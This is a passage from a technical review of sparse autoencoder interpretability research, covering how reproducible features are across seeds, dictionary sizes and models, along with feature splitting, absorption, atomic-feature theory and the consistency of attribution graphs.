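
where $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. This is the average similarity under the best pairing, with no cut-off. It ignores the sign, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is generous, since SAE activations usually can't be negative and opposite directions then represent different things.

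Among SAEs with 16,384 features trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored 0.82 and standard SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.47. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57.

For each type of SAE, these scores come from the setting where Song and colleagues found the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia, this was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried. A researcher who chose $k$ to rebuild the activations more accurately would probably get less agreement.

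The score of 0.82 is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but the use of different measures is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Of the TopK pairs, 83 per cent had a similarity above 0.58, so no more than 83 per cent could pass a cut-off of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia features had an average similarity of 0.72 when the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 when they did not, so their overall average must be below 0.72. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and a different part of the model.

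The two studies differ on which type of SAE is more consistent. A likely reason is dead features, which are almost never active. A dead feature gets little training, so its direction may stay close to its random starting point and match nothing in another run. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many dead features, and PW-MCC includes them in the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term to revive dead features, and their L1 SAEs were again more stable than their TopK ones. This fits the explanation, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

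Common features were more consistent across seeds than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, the rarest group of features had an average similarity of 0.51 and the most common group 0.96. Song and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which some groups of features occurred more often than others. A group's number of dictionary entries grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group twice as common had about 2.6 times as many entries. Rare groups had too few entries to represent all their features, and the features that the SAE did learn could vary from run to run.

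Artificial data also let researchers compare how well runs agree with each other and how well they recover the true features. When the data had 80 true features and the SAE had room for 160, the learned dictionaries matched the true one with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several learned features can match the same true feature well, so different runs learn different ones. Some of the gap comes from the calculation, because the first score averages only the best 80 matches and the second averages all 160. Still, two SAEs can disagree even though each contains a good version of every true feature. When the data had 800 true features and the SAE had room for only 80, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs fell to 0.60.

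### A dictionary with fifteen features

The highest agreement comes from a very small dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted to classify the steps a language model takes when reasoning through a problem. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained an SAE with only 15 features on the averages.

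They trained this SAE with five different seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs, using one-to-one matching and a similarity cut-off of 0.7. On average, 14 out of 15 features (93.3 per cent) matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886.

Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to the restricted dictionary. With so few features, the SAE must use them for the patterns that account for most of the variation between sentences, and these depend more on the data than on the seed. It also has little room to split broad patterns into narrower ones, and there are many ways to make such splits. Averaging over sentences helps too, because it removes much of the detail that a larger dictionary would represent.

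Song and colleagues' experiment with 80 dictionary entries for 800 features shows that a small dictionary is not enough by itself to make SAEs trained with different seeds find the same features. Their result may differ from those on reasoning text because all 800 features were equally common, so training did not favor any particular selection of 80. In reasoning text, a few patterns are probably more common than the rest.

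Fifteen features can describe the broad type of a sentence, but not the token-by-token computation that a circuit is meant to explain. The result shows that SAEs trained with different seeds can agree, but at a much coarser level of detail than most feature circuits use.

### How often a feature reappears

Comparing two SAEs shows how many features they share, but not whether the same features would appear in a third. If half the features match, half of them may appear in every run, or each may have an even chance of appearing. To distinguish these possibilities, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. All the runs used the same activations in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights.

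They took one SAE as a reference and checked each of its features against the other 95 SAEs. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of the other SAEs with a feature at similarity} \ge 0.7}{95}.$$

A feature that has a match in 38 of the other runs has a probability of 0.4. A feature counts as stable if its probability is at least 0.95, which requires a match in at least 91 runs, and as unstable if its probability is at most 0.05, which allows matches in at most four.

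The average probability was about 0.75, so two runs could be expected to match on about three quarters of their features. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the matching used only decoder directions. Around half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent. They also tended to respond to spelling. A typical unstable feature was active on words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one was active on reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatically written descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

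Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting some of each to zero. They measured how well the SAE still rebuilt the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it used the rebuilt activations. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are less active, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage on both measures. Removing the unstable ones had only a small effect. Most of the information that the SAE captures therefore seems to be in its stable features.

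The size of that part depends on the type of SAE. For example, a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold that each feature has to exceed to be active. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at the same layer, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
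| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and accurate reconstruction, but the type of SAE matters even when reconstruction is about equal. The second L1 SAE explains almost as much variance as the first TopK SAE and has far fewer unstable features, though it uses nearly three times as many active features.

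Among the TopK SAEs, stability fell as $k$ rose. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much sharper fall at higher values, from about 64 per cent of features stable at $k = 64$ and 56 per cent at $k = 128$ to almost none at $k = 256$. The same study used six statistics from a single run to predict which features were stable, and the prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time. Researchers may therefore be able to identify features that are probably unstable without training dozens of SAEs.

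More training does not eliminate the instability. After 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment were still unstable, and the figure had levelled off. The proportion also varied between models and layers. In SAEs with 16,384 features, it was 22 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3 per cent in layer 10, and at most about 4 per cent in the three Gemma-2 2B layers they tested.

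In the same study, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer stable features, so stability is not just a product of the SAE's training procedure. Many features of this untrained network still had descriptions that predicted well where they were active. An SAE can therefore appear interpretable even if its features are arbitrary, and retraining it with another seed can reveal that they are.

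### Different features in the same subspace

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something that every run finds. To distinguish these possibilities, Gerasimov and colleagues examined the unstable features as a group. They first measured how many dimensions the directions effectively occupy, using

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right),$$

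where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the directions spread equally over $r$ dimensions and do not extend into any others, the effective rank is $r$. For unstable features it was between 59 and 65 per cent of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for an equal number of stable features.

They then tested whether the unstable features from different runs lie in the same subspace. They took the main directions of these features in one SAE and measured how much of the unstable features in another SAE those directions captured. The directions captured nearly as much as the second SAE's own main directions did, so the individual features changed from run to run but covered a similar subspace.

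A small artificial example from Gerasimov and colleagues shows how this can happen. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and the other 20 all lying in the same plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

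As in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, sparsity does little to favor the true directions, so SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the plane differently.

This may not be the whole explanation, even in the artificial example. If two SAEs each had several directions spread around the same plane, most directions in one would be within 46 degrees of a direction in the other, which is close enough to pass the usual cut-off. But as few as a quarter of the features reappeared, which suggests that the learned features also mixed in directions from outside the plane.

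In the artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues could still recover some information about the true features. They selected activations with exactly one unstable feature active and subtracted the contributions of the stable ones, which should leave something close to one of the true features in the plane. When they grouped these remainders into 20 clusters, the cluster centres matched the true features much better than the SAE's own directions did, but they had to know in advance how many features to look for.

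The shared subspace is weaker evidence in real language models than the artificial plane might suggest. An effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent means about 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65 per cent of a random direction's squared length. Knowing that a feature lies mostly in such a large subspace therefore does little to narrow down its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

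### Building a dictionary from stable features

If stable features carry most of the information, it may be possible to build an SAE from them alone. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 that reappeared most often as the starting dictionary of a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as a standard SAE and had fewer unstable features. An SAE that started from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for equally long.

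On a standard set of tests, the new SAE's features were slightly easier to describe automatically, with a mean score of 0.850 versus 0.818. The new SAE did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing features changes specific information in the model (0.258 versus 0.269, and 0.090 versus 0.107).

The brief training made some of the selected features less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can still help reconstruct activations. The method requires training several SAEs first, so it does not show that a single training run could achieve the same stability.

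### From stable features to stable circuits

The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter" for SAE research. The experiments support this recommendation for reconstruction and for next-token prediction averaged over ordinary text. They do not trace a circuit for any behaviour or compare the attributions that two SAEs give for the same prompt.

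A feature can have little effect on average loss and still matter for a particular behaviour. For example, a feature for words that begin with "Tor" is rarely active, so removing it would barely change the average loss, but it could be essential to a circuit that completes the name "Toronto". A researcher who discarded unstable features because of their small average effect might lose part of the explanation for that behaviour.

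Even if two SAEs share most of their features, a circuit found with one may include features that the other lacks. Suppose a circuit contains ten features and each has a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another SAE, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reappear is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all ten reappear is about 60 per cent. In practice, these chances are probably not independent, and the features in a circuit may be more stable than average.

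The circuit may change even if all ten directions reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features using only their decoder vectors, and two features with similar directions can be active on different inputs if their encoders differ. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes reporting both how many pairs have similar directions and how many pass a test of their effect on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

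## Do the features change with the size of the dictionary or with the trained model?

Researchers have to choose how many features an SAE will have before training it, and nothing in the network gives the right number. The choice matters because larger dictionaries add features and also replace some of the features found in smaller ones with narrower features or with mixtures of several.

### Splitting and absorption

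Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* by looking for features of Gemma-2-2B that track the first letter of a token. In one SAE, two features divided the tokens that start with L, with one active on lowercase l and the other on capital L.

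To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful feature for each letter, then added a second feature. They counted a split if this raised the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03. Cao, Nhat and colleagues still use this test in *Tree SAE* (2026).

The split for L is fairly harmless, because the two features are easy to interpret and together cover the same tokens as a single "starts with L" feature. Other splits are harder to interpret. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on the indirect object task. The two names can appear in only two orders, but the SAEs split this order into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts that share no clear meaning. These features were more similar across seeds and datasets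 than chance would predict, so the splitting was not just due to randomness in one training run.

Feature absorption is more misleading, because a general feature is inactive on some inputs where it should be active. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

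They confirmed this by ablation. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing the feature no longer had a significant effect if they subtracted the "starts with S" component from its direction beforehand.

As in the earlier base64 example, the sparsity penalty is lower when the SAE uses one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues showed the effect of this with four artificial features at right angles and an SAE with exactly four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the SAE's entry for feature 0 did not activate if feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two. Absorption therefore occurred even though the SAE had the right number of entries.

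They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the rate, since it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes over.

### New features and composites

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs find "canonical units", which would be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

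To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. They call a feature novel if adding it improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding the feature makes the reconstruction worse, they call it a reconstruction feature. The smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice, so the new feature can replace similar features in the smaller SAE.

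Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, they classed a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them reduced the smallest SAE's squared error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

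The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. This is a different problem from disagreement between seeds, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of features had a counterpart above 0.7. (They did not require one-to-one matches, which makes the figure somewhat generous.)

Some reconstruction features resembled several features in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined those features into composites. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, a dictionary with six entries needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have a feature for each combination, so it needs only one active feature for a blue square, but it then has no feature for "blue" alone.

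To see whether features could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE, in place of activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

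The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse.

This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those components, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The Einstein feature may contain something specific to Einstein that the four or so parts leave out. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

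### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting and composition are compatible with a single underlying set of features. They assume that a model represents every input $x$ as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero and none is negative. They also require the directions $a_i$ to be different enough for the strengths to be recoverable from $f(x)$. The features in this sum are the atomic ones.

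They prove that if every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can describe all the inputs exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries would need at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. The result goes further than Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which applies only to dictionaries of the same size, but the result still allows a larger dictionary that uses $K$ or more active features.

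Their second result concerns dictionaries that are too small, as any real SAE may be. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all but the $m$ most common features. A dictionary with $m$ entries and close to the lowest possible error recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover the most common features first and then progressively rarer ones.

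The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. For a dictionary of 32,768 entries, that is about 181 times an unknown constant.

A version of this result covers hierarchies, which seems to contradict the absorption experiment. The two differ in what they assume about the features' strengths. Let $p$ be the general feature and $c$ the narrow one. One can always write

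$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p - z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_p + a_c).$$

The right-hand side describes absorption, since the narrow feature's direction includes the general one. If the two strengths are always equal, the first term is zero and the general feature does not activate. This was possible for Chanin and colleagues because all their artificial features had a strength of exactly 1. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths vary and that the narrow feature can be stronger. The general feature's activation, $z_p - z_c$, would then sometimes have to be negative, which an SAE cannot output.

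Likewise, one combined "blue square" feature can replace "blue" and "square" without error only if their strengths always keep the same ratio. How much feature strengths vary independently in real language models is an open question, but the "short" example shows that absorption happens in these models.

Even under these assumptions, a hierarchy does not have a unique dictionary. For any positive $\lambda$,

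$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

Changing $\lambda$ changes the narrow feature's direction and the general feature's strength, but not which inputs activate each feature. Peng and colleagues regard these versions as equivalent because they are active on the same inputs. They are not equivalent for attribution, because an attribution score depends on both direction and strength.

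### Splits that reverse

If the theory is right, a general feature that splits as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues looked for this in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, raising the number of active features from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

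One test used single English words. For each SAE, they found the feature that best identified words starting with "a" and measured how many words with particular two-letter beginnings activated it:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead of the general feature, and each had a component of the general "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general feature again covered nearly all the words, and the narrower features were also present.

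The dip disappeared when all the SAEs used 128 active features, so it probably occurred mainly because the smaller ones could use too few. Too few active features may also explain some of Leask and colleagues' composites. Their SAEs grew from 3,072 to 98,304 features, but the average number active stayed between 42 and 44. If Peng and colleagues are right, a dictionary that grows this way should keep producing mixtures. No one has tested this by repeating the GPT-2 experiment with more active features.

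### How much of the dictionary persists

Peng and colleagues call a feature persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE they trained on the same model. For each larger SAE, they match as many features as they can one-to-one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of features were persistent for the Gemini embedding model and 69.4 per cent for the Nemotron one.

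At this cut-off, a feature for blue squares could count as a match for "blue", because an equal mixture of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.707 to each. Comparing when the features are active helps distinguish them, because "blue" would also be active on blue circles. With a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations, the persistent share was 59.7 per cent for Gemini and 66.4 per cent for Nemotron, so loose matching of directions does not explain most of the persistence.

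They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with one other seed each:

| Dictionary size | Active features | Matched across seeds | Persistent, first seed | Persistent, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 48.5% | 48.8% |

The share of features that two seeds have in common falls sharply at the largest size. Size may not be the only reason, because the largest SAE also used twice as many active features. All three SAEs also trained for the same number of steps, so each feature in a larger dictionary got less training. The share of features that persist is nearly the same for both seeds, but this does not show that the same features persisted.

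As the dictionary grows, the number of matched features rises even though their share of the dictionary falls. The two largest retrained SAEs have 17,856 features in common, more than four times as many as the 4,096-feature dictionary contains, so they agree on far more than a few hundred broad topics. Matched features tend to be active more often. In the dictionaries with 16,384 features or more, a persistent feature was active more often than a non-persistent one in 80 to 92 per cent of comparisons.

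This supports a stable core of common features that grows with the dictionary, as the atomic theory predicts. But nearly half of the features at a dictionary size of 32,768 depended on the seed, so the result does not establish a privileged set of features for the whole dictionary. The theory can explain the seed-dependent features as mixtures that a larger dictionary would separate, but Peng and colleagues did not retrain their two largest SAEs to see whether the disagreement between seeds shrinks.

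Their simulations suggest that real embeddings are further from the ideal than the theory assumes. With 4,096 known features and an SAE that used the correct number of active features, about 94 to 96 per cent of features persisted, even with a stricter cut-off of 0.8 for the correlation between activations.

The core also depends on choices other than size. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, pairs of SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. When they replaced the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE, which used 32 active features, with one that used 128, the persistent share fell from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent. All these results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next test.

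### Features in separately trained networks

The original Rashomon problem concerns different networks that perform equally well. Researchers cannot directly compare feature directions between two networks, because each network has its own coordinates. The Gemini vectors have 3,072 entries and the Nemotron vectors have 4,096. Even networks of the same size may represent the same concept along different directions.

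One solution is to match individual features by their activations. If two models share the same underlying features, then $f(x) = Az(x)$ in one and $f'(x) = A'z(x)$ in the other, where the directions $A$ and $A'$ differ but the strengths $z(x)$ are the same. A feature should then be active on the same texts in both models. Peng and colleagues compared their two largest SAEs this way and found about 11,000 matching pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7 (about 8 per cent of each dictionary) and 27,000 with at least 0.5 (about 21 per cent).

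Some of the shared features were specific, such as one for milkvetch plants and another for trigonometric half-angle identities, so two separately developed models can lead to the same narrow features. The low overall share is harder to interpret, because two SAEs trained on the same model would also disagree, and there is no figure for how much they disagree at this size. The search also considered only the most promising candidates for each feature, and the Nemotron model often received a shorter part of the text than the Gemini model. Both would reduce the number of matches.

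A weaker kind of universality concerns the feature space as a whole, the subject of *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Suppose the second model's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, so that $A' = QA$ for a rotation $Q$. Then

$$A'^{\top}A' = A^{\top}Q^{\top}QA = A^{\top}A,$$

which means that the angles between features are the same in both models. One can test for this without finding the rotation, by pairing features and comparing the angles.

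However, two spaces can match perfectly while their dictionaries differ. Two SAEs for the same network are trained on identical activations, so no rotation is needed to align the spaces, but the two Gemini SAEs with 32,768 features still matched on only 54.5 per cent of them. Similar spaces make it more plausible that two networks represent the same information, but they do not determine how that information is divided into features.

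*SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for several language models, which could let researchers reuse a feature's description from one model to the next. But its features correspond across models by design, so this correspondence is not evidence that separate dictionaries would have agreed.

The experiment closest to Breiman's, in which only the network's random seed changes, used small networks that solve physics equations. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained several networks for each equation from different seeds, then three SAEs on each network. SAEs trained on the same network agreed poorly, with an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched features, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable across networks.

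Retrained networks can thus have similarly localised computation even when SAEs trained on the same network find different features. Physics networks are very different from language models, so the numbers may not carry over, but the same confusion could arise in both. A researcher who trains one SAE on each of two networks and finds different features cannot tell whether the networks differ or only the dictionaries. She needs to train at least one more SAE on each network to measure how much dictionaries differ when the network stays the same.

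## When two dictionaries differ, do their attributions differ too?

Two SAEs with different features can still support the same explanation of a behaviour. If they produce the same reconstruction of an activation, they must agree on some facts about the reconstruction's effect on the output, even if they divide that effect differently among their features. When the effect is linear, simple algebra shows which facts they must agree on.

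### Same total, different shares

Suppose that changing an activation $h$ by a vector $v$ changes the output $M$ by $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient. An SAE splits the activation into $h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + r$, and the score of feature $i$ is $z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$. The scores add up to

$$\sum_i z_i\,(g \cdot d_i) = g \cdot \sum_i z_i d_i = g \cdot (\hat{h} - b),$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The error term accounts for the remaining $g \cdot r$.

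No individual feature appears on the right-hand side, so two SAEs with the same reconstruction and the same constant $b$ give the same total score across their features, though the individual scores may all differ.

For example, let the activation be (3, 1) and the gradient (1, 2), with no constant and no error. One dictionary has a feature along each axis, and another has the same two directions turned by 45 degrees:

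| Feature direction | Activation | Gradient along it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 6 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | −0.71 | −1 |

Each pair of scores adds up to 5. With the axes as features, a researcher would report that both features raise the output, but with the turned directions she would report that one raises it and the other suppresses it. Ablation would support either report, because removing the component along (1, −1)/√2 raises the output by 1.

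Other angles give other scores. When the two directions are at right angles, the score of one feature can lie anywhere between

$$\frac{g \cdot h - \lVert g \rVert \lVert h \rVert}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{g \cdot h + \lVert g \rVert \lVert h \rVert}{2},$$

which in this example is between −1.04 and 6.04. The lower limit is negative unless $g$ and $h$ point in exactly the same direction, so there is nearly always some choice of axes that produces a suppressing feature.

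### Claims about groups of features

The plane raises the output by 5 under both dictionaries, but the claim that this feature lowers the output by 1 holds for only one of them. Likewise, in larger dictionaries, if a group of features in one SAE adds the same vector to the activation as a group in another, the two groups have the same total score.

The two groups' totals can differ even if the groups span the same subspace. In the earlier example with directions $a$, $b$ and $c$, the activation (2, 1) equals both $2a + b$ and $a + \sqrt{2}\,c$. With the gradient (1, 2), feature $a$ has an attribution of 2 in one code and 1 in the other, despite having the same direction in both, because $b$ and $c$ can together reproduce $a$. The totals are certain to agree only if no combination of the other active features from both codes lies in the group's subspace.

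Gerasimov and colleagues found similar subspaces for unstable features, so it is plausible, but not guaranteed, that the combined scores would be similar too. Since stable features carry most of the signal on ordinary text, the disagreement may also affect only a small part of the total.

Even when the dictionary stays the same, the average of the feature directions in a circuit can be more stable than the circuit's edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) traced feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B for two tasks, each with two random draws of example prompts. Between the two draws, the circuits' edges had an overlap of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on the other. The method then averages the feature directions in each circuit, and these averages had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97.

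### When the effect is not linear

The identity gives exact effects only in a linear model, such as the frozen version of a network used to build an attribution graph. The original network may respond differently to a large change.

Suppose the output stays at 0 until $g \cdot h$ reaches 4, then rises by 1 for every further unit. At the activation (3, 1), $g \cdot h$ is 5, so the output is 1. Removing either axis feature takes $g \cdot h$ below 4 and lowers the output by 1, so the two ablation effects add up to 2. With the turned directions, removing one feature lowers the output by 1 and removing the other raises it by 1, so the effects add up to 0. Even the totals no longer match, although both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly.

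The gradient scores still add up to 5 for both dictionaries, but removing the whole activation changes the output by only 1. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as all the features are scaled down to zero together, gives the correct total of 1 for either dictionary. The shares still differ, at 0.6 and 0.4 for the axes and 1.2 and −0.2 for the turned directions.

When researchers trace the effect of one feature on another, the SAE adds a non-linearity. In a TopK SAE, a small change in its input can replace one of the top $k$ features with another, whose activation jumps from zero to roughly the cut-off value. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active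 in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

An ordinary attribution graph misses these changes because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention. On one of the Pythia-70M pairs, the median error in the predicted change was 0.74 times the size of the true change. When Li used the predicted scores to select the active features again, the error fell to 0.12. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose features grow gradually from zero, the ordinary prediction was already quite accurate, with an error of 0.075. The reliability of a graph's predictions therefore depends partly on the type of SAE.

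### The same connections with different seeds

No published study appears to have traced the same language-model behaviour through to the output using SAEs trained with different random seeds, then compared the resulting circuits. The closest is another experiment by Li, which compares the connections between features in two neighbouring layers.

Li trained TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with six different seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 32 of them active at a time. For a given position in a text, the graph is the matrix

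$$W = EJD,$$

where $D$ contains the directions of the layer-3 features, $J$ describes how a small change in layer 3 affects layer 4, and $E$ is the encoder of the layer-4 SAE. Each entry of $W$ gives the effect of one earlier feature on the encoder's score for one later feature.

Let $A$ and $B$ be two seeds. If every direction in $A$ is a combination of directions in $B$, so that $D_A = D_B M$, and the same holds for the encoders, so that $E_A = N E_B$, then

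$$W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M.$$

A researcher could then calculate one graph from the other, even if no feature had an exact counterpart. Real SAEs satisfy these equations only approximately, so Li looked for the best sparse combinations and measured how much of $A$'s graph they reproduced. A score of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means the combinations did no better than an empty graph.

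| Part of A's graph | How Li reproduced it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All features | One-to-one matches in B | 0.22 |
| All features | Sparse combinations of B's features | 0.57 |
| Active features | Combinations of any of B's features | 0.85 |
| Active features | Combinations of B's active features only | 0.47 |

One-to-one matching reproduces little of the graph because most features have no single counterpart. Li could represent only 20 per cent of the directions with a single direction from another seed. Matching each feature to a combination of features works much better, so the two SAEs contain much of the same information about how the layers interact.

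However, attribution graphs usually show only active features, and under that restriction the score fell from 0.85 to 0.47. Most of the loss involved features just below the cut-off. Li recovered 73 per cent of the loss by adding back the tenth of $B$'s inactive features closest to the cut-off, whereas adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. Two SAEs can therefore contain similar connections but give quite different graphs, because different features fall just below the cut-off in each.

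The experiment covers one pair of layers in a very small language model, and it uses general text instead of a particular task. It doesn't show whether people would describe the graphs differently, or whether the differences matter for any behaviour.

For transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares individual features across seeds. In most training configurations, more than half of the features that two seeds shared in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B corresponded to single neurons. Wider transcoders didn't add many new stable features. If other layers are similar, much of the reproducible part of a transcoder graph may correspond to neurons the model already had.

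### Removing a feature and its match

Another way to compare two SAEs is to remove a feature and its counterpart separately and see whether the network responds similarly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, also by Li, does this for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The paper covers three settings, each with five SAEs trained from different seeds. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm to match them with features in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

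For each pair, Li measured how removing each feature changed the model's output on 500 images. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the original feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

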